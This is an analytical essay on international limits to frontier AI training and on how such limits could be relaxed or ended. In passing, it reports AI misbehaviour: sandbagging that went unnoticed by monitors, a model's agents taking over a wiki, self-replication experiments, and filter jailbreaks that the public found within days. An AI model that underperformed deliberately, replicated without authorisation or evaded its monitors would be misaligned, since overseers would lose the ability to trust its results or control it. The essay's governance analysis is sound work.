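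The waiting period limits how quickly one AI generation can follow another. If each generation has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most four to six generations a year, even if training takes no time. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would allow up to 26 generations a year.

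Inspectors could check this rule without measuring danger, which makes it much easier to apply than OpenAI's ceiling. But the wait ends without anyone having to show that the model is safe. The agency can extend the wait if researchers find problems during it, but Amodei does not say which findings would justify an extension. The rule also depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable. A company that made ten small improvements, each below that level, might never have to wait.

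The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Eli Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). These are middle values from wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. A permanent 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four.

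Lifland welcomes the waiting period but would make it longer. He doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, the proposed law's waiting period would end long before researchers had finished. He would pause AI research now and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of this disagreement is about how many years alignment will take, and neither side can show that its estimate is right.

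The last of Amodei's principles is closest to OpenAI's second. Under Amodei's principle, an agency would block models that reached certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Unlike OpenAI, Amodei specifies who would decide, but he gives no thresholds. OpenAI names a measure and a first subject for the tests. A lawmaker could reasonably combine the two proposals but would still need to set the numbers.

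Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The delay is costly for the company, but it is a weak example of a ceiling because Anthropic has not published what would satisfy it. Smaller research projects have continued, and Lifland's group estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic calls its voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. According to thezvi, the prospectus for its stock market listing says that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

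### Red lines

A red line forbids a particular act or ability instead of a general level of capability. The best-known red line forbids autonomous self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself and keeps the copy running without human permission. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 agreed that no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".

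A rule against building AI that is able to replicate itself without authorisation is easier to explain than a limit on perplexity scores, and self-replication would matter in most accounts of how a takeover could happen. The rule also needs no condition for relaxing it, since people are unlikely to want unauthorised self-replication later. However, the word "able" causes difficulty. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely downloadable models, given software for running commands and told to replicate, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The copies stayed under the researchers' control, but on a strict reading of "able", developers had already broken the rule.

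A ceiling on self-replication could, for example, apply only to models that can obtain their own server, pay for it and survive an attempt to remove them. Those abilities would be a better sign of danger than copying alone, but testers would have to choose how much help to give the model, and that choice would affect which models exceed the ceiling. Regulators could instead prohibit unauthorized copying rather than the ability to copy. The law would then have to define authorization carefully, because ordinary software already starts and stops thousands of copies of a model as demand changes. Inspectors would also discover a violation only after it had happened, when it might be too late to reverse. A ban on copying would also not cover agents that break into another company's servers without copying themselves.

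The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It suggested prohibiting, among other things, unauthorised self-replication and systems that people cannot shut down. One strength of the call was its deadline, which let anyone check whether governments had acted. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have reached such an agreement. The United States has set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and several American companies have signed a voluntary White House accord on safety standards, but neither is a binding international ban.

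US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A permanent ban doesn't need a test for when to lift it, but inspectors would still need a test for whether a system is superintelligent. They would have to apply it before the system existed, or at least before it became too capable to stop, so they would need a proxy for superintelligence.

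### Choosing a proxy for danger

Computing power is the easiest proxy to check. Developers know roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, and large data centres are hard to hide. A framework Anthropic published in June 2026 covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have large AI revenues or research budgets. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic expected to replace this figure with capability thresholds eventually, because dangerous models will probably need less computation over time.

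A ceiling based on perplexity handles gains in training efficiency better than one based on computation. If the computation needed for the same performance halves every nine months, the rate Barnett cites, a fixed limit on computation would allow the equivalent of 16 times as much after three years. A perplexity ceiling would not loosen this way, because a more efficient pretraining method would lower the model's perplexity score. For this reason, one METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity much better than computation alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure. But neither measure detects a model that became dangerous through reasoning or later training.

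Capability tests can detect such a model, since they measure what it does. Of the three, they measure danger most directly, but they are also the easiest to get wrong. Testers have to build or obtain the model first, think of the right test, and get the model to try its best. Under a ceiling, a company that wants permission to continue has a reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities. A misaligned model could also have a reason to underperform, and OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without its monitors detecting it. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. He thinks contested judgements about which models to block are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

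Using several proxies helps less when they miss the same models. Suppose each of the three misses 20% of dangerous models. If the misses were independent, only 0.8% of dangerous models would get past all three. But a modest base model that gained its dangerous abilities through reinforcement learning could stay under both the computation and perplexity limits, leaving only the third proxy to catch it, with a 20% chance of missing it. Stopping whenever any proxy reaches its limit also stops more safe models. If each proxy wrongly stopped 10% of safe models, and these errors were independent, the three together would stop about 27%.

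Using each proxy for a different purpose would make more sense. Computation could determine which developers the rules cover. Perplexity could trigger a halt during pretraining, before there is a finished model to test, and capability tests could trigger one at later stages. None of them should be enough to lift a halt. If a model crosses the perplexity limit but passes every capability test, the testers may have missed its new abilities. Pachocki proposed the limit because of this possibility.

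## Conditions for ending an international limit on AI

Most people who propose an international limit on AI still want the benefits of advanced AI eventually, so they need a rule for lifting the limit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examines what that rule could be. He argues that earlier work has naturally concentrated on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end.

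### Relaxing a limit and ending it

Finke's example is an agreement between NATO's members and China that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model. Meeting a relaxation condition raises the cap, while meeting a termination condition ends the agreement for good. Finke treats termination as an extreme form of relaxation, because a high enough cap would restrict nobody. He expects the cap to rise in gradual steps.

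Raising the cap gradually lets governments learn between increases, but each increase is also a chance to make a mistake. Suppose the cap has to rise a hundredfold and each increase triples it, so governments need five increases. If each decision has an independent 5% chance of approving an unsafe increase, the chance of at least one mistake is about 23%. A single large increase would take only one decision, but testers would know much less about the models it allowed. Small increases are probably still safer if governments can lower the cap again, although lowering it would not remove the models developers had already trained.

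A country might leave an agreement because the agreement has achieved its purpose, or because the country no longer wants to be bound. Finke wants rules that make the first kind of exit more likely and the second less likely. This matters a lot in Finke's scenario, where no country can switch off another's AI chips and signatories would obey mainly to protect their reputations.

### How earlier treaties end

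Finke surveyed nine earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None contains criteria that would void the whole treaty once met. Most of their exit rules cover what happens when a country wants to leave before the goal is achieved.

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty committed the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their nuclear forces. It had a 15-year term that they could extend by five years. Either country could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. None of these terms depended on whether nuclear war had become less likely. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, had no time limit but a similar withdrawal clause. The United States used that clause to withdraw in 2002, and President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists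 and rogue states.

An AI limit is supposed to last until the restricted activity can safely resume. Arms treaties were not meant to pause missile building until it was safe, so they are an imperfect guide. Commercial whaling is a closer precedent, though Finke doesn't discuss it. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling and promised to reconsider by 1990. Its scientists developed a method for setting sustainable catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994. Solving this technical problem did not end the halt, which is still in force because members never agreed on the inspection rules to go with the method and some oppose whaling on principle. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

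### Four tests for a condition

Finke proposes four desiderata, or tests, for a relaxation condition:

- Accuracy means that the condition tracks whether people have adequately dealt with the risks. It should do so even when companies are trying hard to satisfy the condition on paper, or when opponents of AI are trying to keep the limit after the danger has passed.
- Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether the condition holds, using evidence that all the signatories trust.
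- Preservation of sovereignty means that a country has a plausible way out if its view of the risks and benefits changes.
- Precedent means that similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

The more accurately a condition for ending the limit indicates whether AI is safe, the harder it usually is to verify. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that doesn't show that AI is safe. The success of alignment research is much more relevant, but much harder to check.

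Finke tentatively ranks accuracy as the most important test, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke bases this ranking on the assumptions that governments expect large economic benefits from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If belief in the danger were stronger, the other three tests would matter less relative to accuracy.

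There is a good case for ranking verifiability above sovereignty. The signatories in Finke's scenario don't trust each other much and can't force each other to stop. If they can't verify a condition, each can claim it has been met whenever that is convenient, which would also make the condition less accurate in practice.

### Seven kinds of condition

Finke then grades seven kinds of condition against the four tests.

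| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Low or medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
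| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Finke gives two different grades for the precedent for setting no ending condition. Even if a treaty has no such condition, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end it if they all agree. In rare cases, a country can also leave because circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke's example is an outside state that gets a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. Finke grades this option medium for accuracy, assuming that governments would agree unanimously only if the risk had fallen. They might also keep the limit long after the risk had fallen.

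A global project would replace competing companies with one developer, which could spend more on safety without falling behind rivals. The signatories could easily confirm that the project existed, but its existence would only partly address the danger, because the project would still need its own rules for when to proceed. If ending the limit required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the limit in place by refusing.

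"Preparedness" covers alignment research, defences against misuse and plans for problems such as mass unemployment. It gets the best grade for accuracy, but there is no agreement on what it should require. Finke considers requiring proofs of safety, which many developers regard as intractable, or a complete list of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers. Another option is to require a system that skilled attackers can't trick into giving harmful answers.

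Passing a test can be misleading, as one such system showed. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model protected by filters, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people beat every case within five days. Both results are possible because, by the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a complete success is compatible with one success every 1,000 hours, and the public can spend far more hours than that. If passing the first test had been a condition for relaxing the limit, it would have been met just before the system failed.

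Finke doesn't add up the grades, but they can be turned into a rough score by counting low, medium and high as 0, 1 and 2 and weighting the four tests 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Preparedness then scores 13 and the absence of incidents scores 11, while no other graded condition scores more than 9. The score for the absence of incidents looks too high, because Finke calls it only "weak evidence" that relaxation would be appropriate, which suggests low accuracy. Grading its accuracy as low reduces its score to 7, which ties for last place.

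### How conditions can mislead

Signatories could ask a council of experts to decide when AI development may continue. In one version Finke considers, the council would compare the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. A government might disagree with the council about how cautious to be, or about how to weigh mass unemployment against a rogue AI. It would then be giving up some authority to people it thinks are wrong.

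The choice of experts can also determine the result. Suppose 40% of researchers think it is safe to raise the cap. A council of nine researchers, chosen at random and needing six votes to approve an increase, has about a 10% chance of approving it. But if governments appoint a new council every year, the chance that at least one of the first five approves is about 41%, even though most of the field disagrees throughout. Companies could raise these odds by funding researchers who share their views, and opponents of AI could lower them in the same way. Governments could make such an approval less likely by requiring two successive councils to agree.

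Experts can also sincerely agree and be wrong, for instance if they all rely on tests that a model recognises as tests. If Irving is right that the basic disagreements will last, a strict requirement for consensus might never be met.

An incident record collected under a cap mainly shows how safe the permitted models are, while the decision to lift the cap is about more capable ones. The count also depends on how much people use AI. If use doubled while incidents per use fell by 40%, the total would rise by 20% even though each use was safer. The maintainers of the AI Risk Repository, a database that Finke cites, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. A group that wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause a few dozen more. A company that wanted to lift it could decide that an awkward event was not an incident, as OpenAI did with its agents' takeover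 of a German wiki.

A fixed end date for the limit is hard to dispute, but it gives developers time to prepare. If they expect the limit to expire, they can stockpile chips, collect data and improve their algorithms, then start a much larger training run as soon as it does. Lobbyists would also know when to apply the most pressure.

Something like this may have happened with warships. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited their size and guns, but it expired at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice. A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a forum discussion, counts 10 new battleships and 141 aircraft carriers after the treaty ended. The Second World War probably explains most of that building, so it is weak evidence about the effect of ending a treaty. The commenter also notes that the United States had improved its ships' performance within the weight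 limits, which is a closer parallel to developers improving their algorithms under a cap on computing power.

Withdrawal clauses leave room for argument over which events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 2003, citing American hostility, and many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. A similar dispute under an AI limit could last longer than it takes to train a model.

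### Five years and four months' notice

Nobody can yet specify a good condition for ending the limit, so Finke recommends imposing it first and working out the condition while it is in force. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research and agreed on binding restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. But Finke reverses this order for AI because the technology changes so fast.

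The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The signatories would have to approve these conditions, which should prevent the organisation from imposing rules that most governments consider far too lax or too strict. If the signatories hadn't agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

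This makes what happens by default very important. A government that wanted the cap gone could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, so the recommendation might become a fixed time limit, which Finke grades low for accuracy. Keeping the limit until everyone agreed to end it would give the same power to a government that never wanted to lift it, as with whaling. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead. Another compromise would be to extend the limit automatically once and then let the cap rise slowly unless the parties agreed on something better. Either side would lose less from a slow rise than from a complete defeat, so both would have less reason to block a deal.

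Any signatory could also withdraw with four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke gives the example of an outside state that has bought enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once could stay ahead. Most comparable agreements have longer notice periods, and four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 that Finke cites. If no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

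The notice period protects the remaining signatories less as the cap rises. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that existing models speed up work on their successors, so a higher cap leaves a country that breaks the limit with less work to do. Suppose such a country needs 12 months to build a dangerous system under the first cap and only three months after several increases. With a four-month notice period, the other countries' time to respond would fall from 16 months to seven. A longer notice period would help them but make the treaty riskier for a signatory worried about a state outside it. The relaxation conditions could deal with this by requiring better monitoring before each increase.

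### The Scher agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a plan from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a much stricter limit than most. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but the coalition would restrict research that helps developers get around the caps.

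The halt could last for decades, until developers can build superintelligence without catastrophic risk. Finke quotes three of the conditions for ending it: an "established consensus" that alignment methods for superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

Together, these conditions are fairly accurate by Finke's standards, because they cover alignment, misuse and the race between developers. They are much weaker on verifiability, because "consensus" has no required share of experts and "strong" controls have no maximum failure rate. Scher and colleagues reject a 10% chance of extinction partly because people take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Using that comparison as a standard would put the acceptable risk at 0.05% or less, but they don't make it a condition. The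 global project would have little precedent, and governments would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty to create it.

An executive council would govern the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. Scher and colleagues want few countries involved in changing the rules so that the agreement stays flexible. A small council could more easily raise the cap when the evidence improved, but the two governments could also more easily raise it because both wanted the economic benefits, while every other country shared the risk.

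### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is much simpler. Its tens of thousands of signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do so safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". The scientific condition has the same problems as an expert council, and the statement also lacks a council to decide when scientists agree.

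Public support is a poor measure of safety, because the public could support a dangerous project or oppose a safe one. But requiring it would take account of consent, which Finke's four tests leave out. Everyone would bear the risk of superintelligence, so it seems reasonable to ask whether they consent. Preserving sovereignty protects a government's freedom to decide, but the government may not decide as its people wish.

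A treaty that made public support a condition for ending the limit would have to define whose support counts and how much is enough. Suppose two large countries have equal populations, and 70% of people in one and 40% in the other are in favour. Then 55% of the combined public is in favour, but most people in the second country are not. Pollsters could also get different results depending on whether they asked about "medical superintelligence" or "machines smarter than humans". A fixed question, asked several times over a few years, would be harder to manipulate than a single poll.

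The statement is a public demand, so it doesn't need this much detail. Its two conditions do show that the signatories are not asking for a permanent ban, and that they don't want scientists alone to decide when the ban ends.

### A pause built into chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a proposal to use hardware to enforce a pause on training frontier models. Factories would switch from making chips that can train these models to making "inference-only" chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training. Countries would register existing training chips and gradually phase them out. In an article carried by Mint, three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, argue that governments could control the supply because a few companies make the necessary equipment. Special research sites might keep some training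 chips under international supervision.

Of the three proposals, this one is best at enforcing a limit, and it would probably also slow down a country that broke one. Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's Astra probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips. A country that left after phasing out its old chips would first have to produce new ones, so the other countries would get more warning than Finke's notice period would give. Fithian acknowledged that the tools for verifying how existing chips are used are still in development.

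The proposed length of about ten years is much harder to assess as a success criterion. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. They are estimating how long governments could enforce the pause, not how long researchers need to make AI safe. By Finke's tests, a fixed ten-year limit would be verifiable and have good precedent, but it would have low accuracy unless governments added another condition.

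Even the ten years are uncertain. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every two years, a developer could match Astra after ten years with about 3,000 of today's chips. If it halved every nine months, the rate Barnett cites for computer vision, about ten chips would be enough. Progress would probably be slower without new training hardware, but governments may still lose the ability to enforce the pause before they can safely end it.

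### A slowdown with a stated purpose

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safety research may need more time than people have between one generation of AI and the next. Using AI systems to do alignment research would help, but they would need time too. Carlsmith thinks critics often avoid this point, and that those who accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down, yet reject slowing down, are planning to die in that case. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

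He is most confident about "building the brakes", which means giving people the option to slow down if they get stronger evidence that they need to. This goal is easier to turn into a success criterion than "make AI safe". Governments could test whether they can locate most AI chips, order a halt and confirm within a week that large training runs have stopped.

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or stopping further progress, from "green-lighting", or approving the next step once it is safe enough. Approval is harder to organise because an international body might need to see algorithms that companies and governments want to keep secret in order to judge a new model. Governments could stop development first and design the approval process later, but they would need that process quickly if they couldn't enforce the halt for long. Finke's plan faces this problem because it leaves the conditions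 for lifting its cap until later. Five years may be enough to write them, but some countries might find ways around the cap within three.

Paul Christiano makes a more urgent version of the argument in his November 2026 lectures, where he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. According to Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who introduced the lectures, Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most.

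In a podcast interview the same month, Christiano said that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed using it for safety reasons, someone might steal the system or the methods for building it. The company would then be in a close race with the thief, and stopping would be even harder. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down.

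thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases the aim as pausing progress on frontier algorithms until both security and alignment are ready. This is a much more demanding exit condition than the one in Wiblin's summary. A company could show that its security had improved by letting a team with the resources of a national intelligence service try to steal a model. Nobody knows of a comparable test for alignment. If the purpose of a slowdown is to make later slowdowns possible, it could reasonably end before researchers have solved alignment, provided that governments were then willing to use the brakes.

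Other proposals have similar intermediate aims. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, calls for a slowdown to build verification against secret projects, independent assessment of dangerous abilities, and shared monitoring of incidents with plans for a crisis. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an American pause as a stopgap until the government has measures that let training resume. For example, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. In both cases, outsiders could check whether the required institutions exist, although that wouldn't show whether they work well.

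### The costs of waiting

Critics of a pause worry about its cost and whether it would end. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 3% in a day, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6% as investors reacted to calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Share prices are a poor measure of the cost to society, however. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expected a pause to slow growth only a little, because companies could keep selling their current models.

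The long-term losses could be much larger, since a pause might delay new medicines and other discoveries. Their size depends on how strict the limit is. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes a slowdown proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo that would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". The losses from a limit like that would be far smaller than those from a complete halt.

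In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress and their colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They worry that governments would regulate badly or leave too much power with a few companies. They would prepare now but slow development only if automated AI research crossed a dangerous threshold. They would slow it by moving resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. This avoids an unnecessary pause. But governments couldn't use the same threshold to decide when to end the slowdown, because AI research is unlikely to become less automated while they wait. They would need a separate exit condition.

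Carlsmith shares some of these concerns. An international limit could concentrate power, give authoritarian states an advantage, or cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. As Barnett argues, a pause could also last indefinitely if companies had to prove something they could never prove. Finke's five-year term partly addresses this because the agreement ends unless governments act to keep it, but the term also reduces safety somewhat.

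Bostrom's 2026 timing model can help to decide how much risk should remain when a limit ends. His formula for the best waiting time, t*, implies that people should launch superintelligence once the remaining risk has fallen to:

p₀ × e^(−r × t*) = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With Bostrom's yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and safety work that cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, people should launch when the chance of killing everyone falls to about 19%. If safety work halved the risk each year, they should wait until it fell to about 3%, because each extra year would remove more of the risk. At the slower rate, a five-year limit would be the right length if the risk started at about 32%, and a ten-year limit if it started at about 53%.

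These thresholds are so high because the model includes only people alive today. With the same background risk of 0.1% a year as in the earlier example, the threshold falls from 19% to about 0.9% for a planner who cares only about humanity's survival. Two governments could therefore agree on every measurement of an AI system's safety and still disagree about lifting the limit. They would have to agree on whose lives count, and how much, before an expert council could tell them whether the risk was low enough.
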